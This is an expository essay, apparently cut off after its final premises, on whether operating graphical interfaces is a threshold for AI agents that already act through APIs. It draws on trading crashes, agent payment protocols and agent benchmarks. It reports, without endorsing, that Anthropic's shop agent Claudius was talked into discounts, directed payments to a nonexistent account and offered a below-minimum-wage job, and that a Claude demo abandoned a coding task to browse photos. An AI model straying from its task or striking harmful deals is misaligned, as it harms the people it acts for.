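# Is operating graphical interfaces a threshold for AI agents that can already act through APIs?

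## APIs, command lines and screens

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns its output into actions, such as placing an order or changing a record. To act on a shop, a bank or a company's internal systems, the agent needs an interface, which is a defined way to send instructions and receive replies. An application programming interface (API) is a set of structured requests that a service's owner lets other programs make. A command line, provided by a program called a terminal, takes typed commands and prints text in reply. A graphical user interface (GUI) consists of the windows, buttons and forms that owners build for people.

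A terminal agent acts by writing and running commands and code, including code that calls APIs. A computer-use agent works a GUI by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. The meaning of "computer-use agent" is not quite settled. *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to all software that controls a computer for its user, through any interface. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) uses the narrower sense, in which the agent takes in screenshots and outputs mouse and keyboard actions.

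*API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for an agent to create the same Google Calendar entry, a one-hour event at 4 pm on March 8. An agent with access to the calendar's API creates the event with one request. An agent working through the GUI opens the calendar in a browser, finds the right day, fills in the fields and clicks to save. More can go wrong in a purchase, so it is the better example to follow in detail.

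### One structured request

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) asked different kinds of agents to order an iPad Pro from a company's internal catalogue. The catalogue ran on ServiceNow, a platform that firms use to manage equipment and support requests. The researchers work for the company that makes it. ServiceNow's API has an address, or endpoint, called `order_now`, which creates the order when it receives a single message with the item's identifier, a quantity and any options.

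Public shops can offer something similar. OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec* sets out how merchants can sell inside ChatGPT, and the body of its opening request can be as short as this:

```json
{ "items": [ { "id": "item_123", "quantity": 1 } ] }
```

The shop's server replies with the cart in the same format, with labelled fields for price, tax, total and delivery options. Another request can add an address or switch to express delivery, and the server sends back the new total. The last request carries the payment data, and the shop creates the order. So a real purchase may take two or three messages where the ServiceNow catalogue needs one, but the buyer's program never has to work out where anything is on a page.

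All this depends on work the shop has already done. OpenAI requires merchants to build five endpoints, send updates about each order and pass a set of conformance checks. Every request must also carry a secret key that identifies the caller. When a request fails, the reply usually gives the reason. If the item has sold out, for example, the reply contains the code `out_of_stock` and a sentence of explanation. A more basic problem is that an agent cannot call a function that the developers never made available through an API. Zhang and colleagues note that this is common in mobile apps, where developers often restrict outside access to keep control of their own systems.

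The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for offering such functions to AI models as ready-made tools. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes, and the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. In the July 2026 version, each call is one self-contained request, such as a call to the tool "search" with the argument "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers download the main software kits for the protocol nearly half a billion times a month.

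An agent limited to a fixed set of tools can only do what those tools allow. The MCP agent in the iPad test found the right catalogue item but could not order it. Bechard and colleagues had installed a widely used open-source server with 83 tools, none of which placed catalogue orders, so the agent filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The researchers blame the narrow tools and not MCP itself, since an agent with one general tool that could send any request to the API did about as well as the terminal agents. Tools for the same job can also differ from one service to another. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated shops with MCP servers and gave each its own function names, parameters and result formats, so their agents had to interpret four different interfaces to essentially the same cart.

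### A script in a terminal

The terminal agent in the same test had a command line, the address of the ServiceNow system and login credentials stored where its commands could use them, but no list of tools. It wrote a command, ran it, read the output and wrote the next one. In the ServiceNow runs that Bechard and colleagues analysed, 97.3% of the agent's tool calls were to `curl`, a small program that sends a web request and prints the reply. A terminal agent doing this kind of task is therefore mostly an API client that composes its own requests.

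Simplified, the script for the iPad comes to two lines:

```
echo '{"quantity": 1}' > order.json
curl -X POST $CREDENTIALS -d @order.json SERVER/items/IPAD_ID/order_now
```

The first line writes the order to a file, and the second sends the file with the credentials attached. Before arriving at these two lines, the agent typed the order into the command itself, where the order's quotation marks clashed with the ones the command line uses. It also tried endpoints that did not exist and got back "404", the web's code for "not found". Then it moved the order into a file, tried other endpoints and completed the purchase.

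Reported errors like these do little damage. Bechard and colleagues found them about as often in tasks that succeeded as in tasks that failed. Errors are more harmful when the system accepts a request but does something slightly different. In a related task, the agent had to order a standard laptop with particular Adobe programs. Given the official documentation, it followed the procedure there, adding the laptop to a cart and then checking out, and received a valid request number. But the first step had dropped the software options, so the order was wrong, and nothing in the reply showed it. Without the documentation, the agent found `order_now` by trial and error and ordered the laptop correctly in 7 tool calls, compared with 19 in the run with documentation.

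Command lines give an agent access to more functions than web services do. Gong and colleagues point out that an agent can use the many existing command-line tools without anyone having to develop an API for them. This access also creates a security risk, because an attacker who slips text into a command may get the computer to run it. Providers usually respond by filtering commands or confining the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. To buy an iPad through a command line, though, the agent still needs credentials and a seller whose system accepts requests from programs.

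### Screenshot, decision, click

A computer-use agent works from screenshots. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a loop in which the software adds a screenshot to the model's input, the model reasons about the next step based on current and past screenshots and actions, and then it outputs a click, a scroll or some typing. The software performs the action and takes another screenshot. To order the iPad, the model might click on the catalogue's search box in the first pass, type the product's name in the second and click on a result in the third, then select the options and quantity and click the order button. The loop stops when the model judges that the task is complete or that it needs something from the user.

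Aggarwal and Welleck write the loop down formally. Let *q* be the task and *h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, …, *o*ₜ) the history so far, where each *o* is an observation of the screen and each *a* an action. The agent π draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on both:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *q*, *h*ₜ)

The software *S* then moves from its current state *s*ₜ to a new one and shows a new screen:

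(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *S*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

The agent's choice depends on *o* and never directly on *s*. If the session has ended on the shop's server or the last iPad has been sold, the agent cannot detect this until the screen shows it. Aggarwal and Welleck's agent may send up to 16 inputs before it looks at the screen again. Once it has 20 screenshots, it discards the 10 oldest but keeps the text of the interaction.

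Clicking in the right place was an early obstacle. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that Claude had to learn to count pixels vertically and horizontally to work out how far to move the cursor. It also compares Claude's view of the screen to a flipbook. Claude receives a series of still images, so it can miss a notification that appears and disappears between two of them.

Many agents that operate web pages read the accessibility tree instead of screenshots, or alongside them. The tree is a text outline of a page's buttons, fields and labels that also serves screen-reading software for blind users. The web agents of Bechard and colleagues could use both the tree and screenshots. Steiner and colleagues turned screenshots off because adding them had lowered performance in earlier tests. Such agents still go through the page that the owner built for people, which is what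 matters for reach, but results about "GUI agents" are not always about reading a screen by sight.

This route is attractive because it needs little preparation. Steiner and colleagues observe that an agent working through ordinary web pages needs no extra work from the shop, whereas MCP needs an API behind it. The agent needs only a page that a person can read, and an account if the page sits behind a login. A person may still have to step in. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to turn to the user for login details and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs, and to ask for confirmation before submitting an order.

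The drawback of graphical interfaces is the number of steps they require. A simple product search means opening the site, finding the search form, filling it in, submitting it and interpreting the results page, and a mistake at any step can spoil the rest. Zhang and colleagues list redesigned layouts and pop-up windows among the common causes of trouble. In the iPad test, the web agent reached the right catalogue page but couldn't navigate the pages that ServiceNow embeds inside other pages. It took a long series of actions and never placed the order. A single run is weak evidence, and across all the tasks the web agents succeeded about as often as the terminal agents, at higher cost. Some early failures were stranger. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations of Claude, the model clicked to stop a long screen recording and lost all the footage, and in another session it left a coding task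 to look through photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

### Screen scraping and robotic process automation

Programs operated screens long before language models did. Screen scraping, which means extracting data from output that a program displays for people, was a common way to use old mainframe applications without rewriting them. In 1986 IBM introduced an API that let a program on a personal computer read the characters on a mainframe screen and send keystrokes back.

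Robotic process automation (RPA) turned the automated use of graphical interfaces into an office product. *Robotic Process Automation* (van der Aalst, Bichler and Heinzl, 2018) uses the term for tools that operate other systems through their user interfaces, as a person would. A typical RPA "robot" copies figures out of one application, applies fixed rules to them and types the results into another. Neither application needs an API or any changes. Office staff can often build the robot themselves from a flowchart, without an IT project.

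The weakness was in how the robot located what to click. The earliest tools recorded a user's exact mouse movements and played them back, so a recorded step might be "click 640 pixels across and 410 down". If a redesign moved the order button, the script kept clicking the old spot, which might now be blank or hold a different button. *A Nascent Taxonomy of Machine Learning in Intelligent Robotic Process Automation* (2025) describes RPA's remedy, which was to identify the button as a logical element of the interface instead of by its coordinates. This helped when buttons moved, but renaming them could still break a script. According to *UFO2* (2025), a paper on an agent system for desktop computers, reordering buttons or relabelling menus can still break RPA scripts silently, and the scripts need frequent human maintenance.

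Software testers, who use similar scripts to check that programs work, had the same trouble. *Adaptive Automation* (2015) mentions tests that broke because a button had moved by one pixel or a link's text had changed. Unexpected pop-ups and slow-loading pages stopped others. When a script could not find its target, it either abandoned the test or went on to the next step, which would most likely fail too.

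The scripts contained no record of what each click was for. A computer-use agent starts from the goal and looks at the current screen before it acts, so it can still find a button that has moved. It can misread an unfamiliar page, but nobody has to record the task beforehand or re-record it when the page changes.

### The first general products

Anthropic released computer use as a public beta on October 22, 2024 (Anthropic, *Introducing computer use*, 2024). Anthropic said it was slow, often made errors, and could not yet drag or zoom. On January 23, 2025, OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, to Pro subscribers in the United States. By November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck had reported that the strongest agents performed comparably through the screen and through APIs.

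OpenAI called the screen a universal interface that would open up a "long tail" of uses out of reach for most AI models. Anthropic, in a passage on safety, instead described computer use mainly as a way to lower the barrier to applying skills that models already had.

Operating screens may be a threshold that changes what agents can do in the economy. An agent that can use whatever a person can use could finish whole jobs that would otherwise stop at the first service without an API. The argument against this is that software was already trading, paying and renting computers through APIs, so operating screens only lets agents do the same things on more services.

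## What software already does in markets without a screen

The strength of this sceptical argument depends on how much of the trading, paying and renting the software does by itself. An economic action, meaning one that commits money, goods or labour, has four parts. Choosing means deciding what to buy or sell, with whom and at what price. Committing means making the deal binding, such as by placing an order that the seller accepts. Paying means transferring the money. Answering for the result means absorbing the loss, dealing with the complaint or facing the regulator when something goes wrong. In the iPad test, whoever wrote the task had already chosen the item, and the agent only had to commit to it.

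### From trading algorithm to exchange

When a pension fund wants to buy 100,000 shares in one company, a single order would push the price up. The fund's broker therefore uses an algorithm to split the order (the "parent") into small pieces ("children") and release them over several hours. Each piece goes to a router, a program that picks an exchange and sends it a message with the share's name, the quantity and the highest acceptable price. The exchange's computer matches the message with an offer to sell and reports the trade back. The router subtracts those shares from the total and continues until it has bought all 100,000. The money and shares change hands automatically a day or so later.

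Algorithms now do much of the world's trading. In India, they accounted for 57% of share trades and 70% of derivatives trades by June 2025, according to the broker Angel One's *Algo Trading Now Makes Up 57% of Equity Cash* (2025). Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* reports that they account for over half of share trading on the National Stock Exchange and around 40% on its rival BSE, after a fourfold rise in a decade. About 63% of hedge funds surveyed by the magazine The TRADE in 2025 said they relied on algorithms for more than half of their trading, according to Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data*. The sums involved are large, with US share trading alone averaging $1.1 trillion a day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026).

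These percentages mostly measure committing. For the pension fund, a person chose the shares, and the software chose only the timing, size and exchange of each order. High-frequency traders' programs also choose what to buy and sell, within limits that the firm's staff set in advance, and often hold it for seconds or less.

### The crash of May 6, 2010

A large order from one mutual fund company helped set off a crash that, as CNNMoney (2010) reported, briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. The sale began at 2:32 pm, according to TraderPlanet's extracts from a joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index worth about $4.1 billion in total, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned.

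The company gave the sale to an algorithm with a very simple rule. According to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*, it aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price and however fast that turned out to be. Roughly,

*s*ₜ = 0.09 × *V*ₜ₋₁

where *s*ₜ is the number of contracts the algorithm sells in one minute and *V*ₜ₋₁ the number that the whole market traded in the minute before. If 20,000 contracts had changed hands, the algorithm would sell 1,800.

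But trading volume can be high even when willing buyers are scarce. High-frequency traders and others bought the first contracts, and each time they resold them, the resale counted as new volume. So the algorithm sold faster, even as the market was running out of people who wanted to keep what they bought. The same company had sold 75,000 contracts once in the previous year, using limits on price and time and some trading by hand. That sale took five hours, at about 250 contracts a minute. On May 6 the algorithm sold roughly 35,000 in less than 14 minutes, or more than 2,500 a minute.

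By 2:42 pm the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was 3.9% below the previous day's close. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate banking committee that it lost another 573 points in the next five minutes and stood 9.16% down at 2:47. That fall was still too small to trigger the trading halt then in force. In some individual shares, over 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% away from those of moments earlier, many at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000 a share. The market then recovered quickly, and the Dow ended the day 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

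The program was not solely to blame. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) saw "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe and a shortage of buyers before the sale began. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records from the E-mini market, found that high-frequency traders behaved on May 6 much as they had on the three days before, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. People at the mutual fund company also made the most important choices, which were to sell and to set no price limit. But the software made the trades, and it made them too fast for anyone to reconsider.

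### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012 is a purer case, because no person wanted the trades. Knight, a US broker, accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, sent out child orders to fill each parent order and was supposed to stop when they added up to the parent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and didn't retest the code.

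In July 2012 Knight installed new software for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The software reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the software to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. From about 8:01 am on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

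Orders that reached the eighth server set off Power Peg, which had lost its counter and so kept trading. From 212 small customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. To fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new software from the other seven servers, where it had been working correctly, and this activated Power Peg there too. By the time they stopped the orders, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

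Knight's senior staff monitored the firm's positions on a screen and saw a large one building up as the market opened. But the display couldn't block orders, lagged when trading was heavy, and didn't show the limits that applied. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it.

The four parts were separate in this case. Nobody chose the trades, but the software committed Knight to them, and Knight had to pay and answer for them. The losses pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, and its successor agreed to a $12 million settlement with the SEC, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. The regulator could act because an SEC rule already required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders and their chief executives to certify those controls every year. Trading software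 can act so freely partly because the law makes a firm, and a person in it, responsible.

### A card charge through an API

Card payments are more ordinary, and software has handled most of the work for years. When a customer checks out at an online shop, the shop's server sends a request to a payment processor. Simplified, the request contains little more than this:

```json
{ "amount": 4900, "currency": "usd", "card": "token_8f3a" }
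```

The amount is in cents, so this is a charge of $49. The token stands in for the card number, so the shop never has to store the number. The processor passes the request to the card network, which forwards it to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software checks the account, looks for signs of fraud and approves or refuses the charge. The answer returns by the same route, usually within seconds. For a monthly subscription, the shop's server sends the request again every month without the customer having to do anything.

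In these cases software makes the payment, but it works for the seller. The buyer still chose the product and committed to it, typically by clicking a button. When software also does the buying, the bank and the shop lose that click as evidence that the customer agreed. The payment protocols of 2025 and 2026 are mostly attempts to replace that evidence.

### How a mandate replaces the click

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has allowed an agent to do. Each mandate is signed with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a person who wants two concert tickets close to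 the main stage, for no more than $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. The person will be away then, so the agent has to buy the tickets alone.

The agent first drafts two "open" mandates, which set conditions but don't specify a particular purchase. It must also tell the user how it understands the task. The user reads the mandates on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code and never on a language model, and approves them with a fingerprint or something similar. The trusted surface then signs them. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so no other agent can use it.

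When the tickets go on sale, the agent fills a cart, and the seller returns a signed description of it. The agent now writes two "closed" mandates for exactly this cart and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the cart, a short code computed from its contents, so the approval would no longer match if someone changed the seats or the price. For the concert, the four records would look roughly like this:

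| Mandate | What it allows | Whose key signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Two tickets close to the main stage | The user's | The seller |
| Open payment | Up to $1,000 from an approved card | The user's | The wallet or other provider of the card details |
| Closed checkout | The exact seats in the cart | The agent's | The seller |
| Closed payment | The exact total for that cart | The agent's | The card provider and the payment processor |

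If everything matches, the card provider issues a payment token, which the agent passes to the seller, and the charge then takes the usual route to the bank. According to PayPal, an earlier version of the protocol attached a small mandate to this charge so that the bank would know an agent was involved, without changing how the card network operates. The seller and the processor return signed receipts. A seller who is unsure what the user wanted can refuse to proceed until the user returns to confirm.

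So the agent can choose within limits, commit and pay without a GUI, and the only screen in the process is for the human. AP2 produces evidence for a dispute but leaves the payment networks to work out who bears the loss. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* lists the user, the agent platform, the model's developer and the merchant as parties who might bear it, and finds no settled answer.

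### Paying by the request

AP2 suits purchases that people might otherwise make themselves. The x402 protocol is for much smaller ones, such as a program paying another company's server for a single piece of data. It is named after error code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for a future in which people would routinely pay to load pages. That never happened, largely because card companies charge a fixed fee per payment, and a fee of, say, 30 cents is more than the whole value of a two-cent sale.

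With x402, a program requests something from a server, which returns code 402 and a price. The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and the server delivers what was requested. Nearly all the money moves in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

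Because the ledger is public, outsiders can measure how much people use it. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain research company TRM, Hodge (2026) counted about $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments since May 2025. Hodge then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million, about half the total, that looked like real commerce.

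Very little of it seems to come from AI agents. A ledger entry looks the same whether an agent or a simple scheduled script made the payment, so Hodge used two tests. The looser one counted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. The stricter one also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. The agents' share was between 0.6% and 7.5%, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million in total. The true figure could be higher, since both tests would exclude an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price. Still, if ordinary scripts make most of the payments on a system built for AI agents, making payments doesn't require a new kind of software.

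In an earlier count that excluded fake and test payments, Visa and the data company Artemis found 109.6 million x402 payments, worth $15.0 million in total, up to April 2026. These totals give an average of about 14 cents per payment, though Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. The Machine Payments Protocol, a similar protocol from Stripe and Tempo, handled only about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026.

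### The card networks' schemes

Visa and Mastercard have adapted their existing networks for purchases by agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol helps shops distinguish legitimate shopping agents from malicious bots, since their defences might otherwise block both. By December 2025 Visa and its partners had completed hundreds of live agent purchases under controlled conditions, and European banks have since completed live purchases too. Mastercard planned to enable all US cardholders for its Agent Pay scheme by the 2025 holiday season. In 2026 it added a version for the small, frequent payments that x402 also targets.

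These schemes are live, but few people use them yet. In October 2026 Visa had nearly 50 active AI partners and expected to double that number within months. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa's chief executive told investors agent commerce would remain "very small" next to the rest of the business through the coming financial year. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its last financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Research that Mastercard cited in July 2026 put agents' share of online purchases worldwide at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value. Some of those purchases may have gone through checkout pages instead of APIs, so these figures are an upper limit for agents that buy without a screen.

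The low volumes are not enough to show that the sceptics are wrong. Agents have hardly used the existing APIs, but that may be because the protocols are new, many shops don't support them, or users don't yet trust an agent with their money.

### One command, one server

Renting a computer takes even less than buying a ticket. Amazon and its competitors rent out servers in their data centres, and a customer with an account can start one with a single command:

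```
aws ec2 run-instances --image-id IMAGE_ID --instance-type m7i.large --count 1
```

The command sends a request to Amazon's API with the customer's credentials. `IMAGE_ID` stands for the software the server should start with, `m7i.large` is the machine size, and the last number is how many to rent. Amazon checks the credentials, starts the server and replies with the server's identifier, without anyone having to open a web page or confirm a price. Amazon starts charging almost immediately and stops only when a person or a program shuts the server down.

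Changing the 1 to 100 rents a hundred servers, if the account's limits allow it. At $3 an hour each, a script that started them and never stopped them would cost its owner $7,200 a day.

Software often makes the choice here too. A company can set a rule that adds two servers whenever the existing ones are more than 70% busy and removes them when traffic drops. The program then rents and returns machines through the night, and Amazon charges the payment method on the account. The account holder owes the money even if the rule was a mistake.

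### Claude as a shopkeeper

All these programs follow fixed rules or work within a narrow task. Language models can take on less strictly defined tasks, such as running a shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a Claude model managing a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge.

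Claudius worked entirely through tools. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices in the checkout system. It could also order stock and ask for someone to fill the fridge by email, but its emails went only to Andon Labs, an AI testing company that acted as the wholesaler and did the physical work. Andon Labs had earlier built Vending-Bench, which tests models on running a simulated vending machine business. The office shop was a way to see what would happen with real customers.

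The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. It let customers talk it into discounts and for a while told them to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Claudius could place orders and set prices, but it often chose badly, and none of these mistakes had anything to do with operating a screen.

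The next phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used newer models and better tools. For example, Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weekly losses largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius also got a web browser for comparing suppliers, so reading pages made for people did help it choose them. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay, so that it would have to ask a human before every purchase.

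Other incidents show why the human check was sensible. Claudius and a second model acting as its chief executive were ready to agree a price in advance for onions to be bought in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. If either deal had gone ahead, the fridge's owners would have been responsible for it.

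Agents can also trade with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold small items for the people they represented, and one offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

An agent that can order and pay may still buy the wrong thing, and newer models remain uneven at choosing products. In November, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 models on 15 shopping tasks, such as finding the right television for a customer who hasn't said exactly what they need. The models had to ask enough questions to justify their choice, and to buy nothing if nothing suited. They passed 57.2% of attempts overall, with the best model passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%. Visa has an interest in better shopping agents, but the result fits what happened at the fridge.

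### Short menus and other people's accounts

The trading cases show that software doesn't need a GUI to do something large, fast and consequential. Knight's router lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, entirely by sending messages to exchanges. Any argument that screens are a threshold therefore has to rest on something other than size or speed.

One possible difference between using APIs and using a screen is the variety of transactions software can carry out. Knight's router could trade listed shares, but it could not hire a lawyer or cancel an office lease. A program with an x402 wallet can buy only from servers that quote a price in the right format, and the command that rents a server from Amazon doesn't work at a company without such an API. In each case, engineers built an interface for one type of transaction because enough money passed through it to justify the work.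 A person running a business deals with many services for which nobody has built such an interface.

The other limit is that software needs an account to trade through. Knight was a registered broker with direct access to the exchanges. Amazon bills a customer who signed up, and AP2 starts from a card that a bank issued to a human. A program can create a blockchain wallet by itself, but someone still has to put money in it, and the seller may not know who did. Identity checks exist largely to stop an agent from getting around this limit by filling in a sign-up form.

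## Three meanings of "threshold" and the two arguments

An agent that can operate graphical interfaces can use more services than one that can't. Whether this makes the skill a threshold depends partly on what "threshold" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

A threshold of kind is a point past which agents can do a type of thing that no software could do before. A new skill doesn't cross one if older software could have done the same action, given enough money and engineering. In that case, the skill only makes the action cheaper or more common. Outside AI, rockets crossed a threshold of kind when one put Sputnik into orbit in 1957. Better balloons fly higher, but none could reach orbit, because balloons need air to float.

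At a tipping point, a gradual gain in skill produces a sudden change in results. Water changes in a similar way as it cools. Its volume changes by less than 0.2% between 20°C and 1°C, but it expands by about 9% when it freezes. It also turns hard, so the jump doesn't depend on measuring volume. To test for a tipping point in agents, we can plot their results against their skill, then switch to another reasonable measure of results and see whether the jump is still there.

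A marker is a level of skill worth tracking to guide decisions, even if nothing changes abruptly when agents reach it. Most US states set the drink-driving limit at 0.08% alcohol in the blood. The risk of a crash rises steadily below and above that figure, but police and courts need a number to act on. A level of skill is a useful marker if people can measure it and can name a decision that should change when agents reach it. For example, a bank might tighten its login checks once agents reach a certain level of skill at using screens, even if that skill made nothing newly possible.

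### Jumps that come from the metric

People can easily see a tipping point where none exists. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and that seemed to appear suddenly in large ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the models' answers.

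If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole sum right with probability *p*⁵. The average number of wrong digits is 5(1 − *p*).

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

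Skill rises by the same amount from each row to the next, and the number of wrong digits falls by one. But a score that counts only fully correct answers stays near zero at first and then climbs steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the size of the model. They assume that its error on each token (a small piece of text, here a digit) shrinks smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, so that

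*p*(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)ᵅ)

where *c* is a positive constant and α a negative one. A score that requires *L* correct tokens in a row is then roughly *p*(*N*)ᴸ, and the longer the answer, the more sudden the climb looks.

They checked this on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which had seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. Larger test sets also showed that the small models got some sums right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for nearly correct answers.

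Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed small language models through training. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, and the researchers recorded the probability that each model gave to the correct next number. Although this measure is continuous, it stayed very low for much of the training and then rose sharply, at a different time in each run. The rise came when the model learned which earlier parts of the text to use. When the researchers copied those learned patterns into a version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

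*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that researchers claim a jump only after using a continuous score where they can, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the wording of the prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible one.

Tests of computer-use agents usually report the share of tasks completed, with no credit for partial completion. A sudden rise in that share may come from a steady fall in errors per step. But a customer gets little from an order that is four-fifths complete, so full completion may be what matters commercially. Showing a tipping point in the economy would require evidence of a jump in results outside the test, such as the value of the work that agents finish in a month.

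### The sceptical argument

The argument against a threshold has three premises:

- **N1.** Software already chooses, commits and pays through APIs.
- **N2.** A GUI lets it do the same things at more services.
- **N3.** More of the same is not a change in kind.

If all three are true, operating screens is not a threshold of kind. It could still be a tipping point or a marker, because a change can be sudden or worth watching without being new in kind.

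Trading algorithms, card payments and automatically rented servers all support N1, though each of those programs works from a short menu.

N2 depends on how finely one sorts actions into types. If the type is "buying a service", an agent that books a plumber through a web form is doing what software has done for decades. If the type is "booking a plumber who can only be reached through a web form", a program limited to APIs has never done it. Neither way of sorting is obviously wrong, and much of the disagreement results from this choice.

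N3 is open to doubt, although it looks like a truism. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the physicist P. W. Anderson's essay "More Is Different", which argued that new properties can appear as a system grows more complex, even if one understands its parts precisely. Reach can work similarly. A courier that delivers to half the addresses in a country can't take over the mailing of ballot papers until it delivers to every address, even though each delivery is the same as before.

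Bechard and colleagues hold a version of the sceptical view for company software. They regard the browser as a shorter route for a minority of tasks and recommend a terminal agent as the default wherever a platform has a good enough API. They concede one gap, in ServiceNow's Flow Designer, where a user can build an automatic routine, such as a daily email to a colleague about urgent incidents, by dragging and dropping its steps. The platform's public APIs give a terminal agent no reliable way to build these routines.

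Their employer, ServiceNow, has a commercial interest in the findings, since agents that work through its API depend on access it controls. The researchers chose platforms that already had extensive APIs, and most of their tasks needed only a few calls to one system. Their results are good evidence that terminal agents suffice under these conditions, but can't show how much of the economy meets them.

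Zhu and Cai (2026) take a related view in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a survey of AI agents. They distinguish between improving an agent's decisions, extending its reach to more tools and services, and making it easier to check and correct. Learning to use a mouse and keyboard mainly extends an agent's reach, but the effect of a click depends on the window's layout, the timing and which field is active. Zhu and Cai therefore describe this as trading structure for reach, and they reject the idea that APIs make an agent "limited" and screens make it "general".

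### The argument for a threshold

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- **T1.** Acting independently means using services that nobody integrated in advance.
- **T2.** Many necessary services exist only as screens for people.
- **T3.** An owner must offer an API to software, while a screen is open to anyone who can use it. GUI skill therefore removes a dependence on owners.

On this view, an agent limited to APIs can act only where someone has prepared the way for it, however clever it is.

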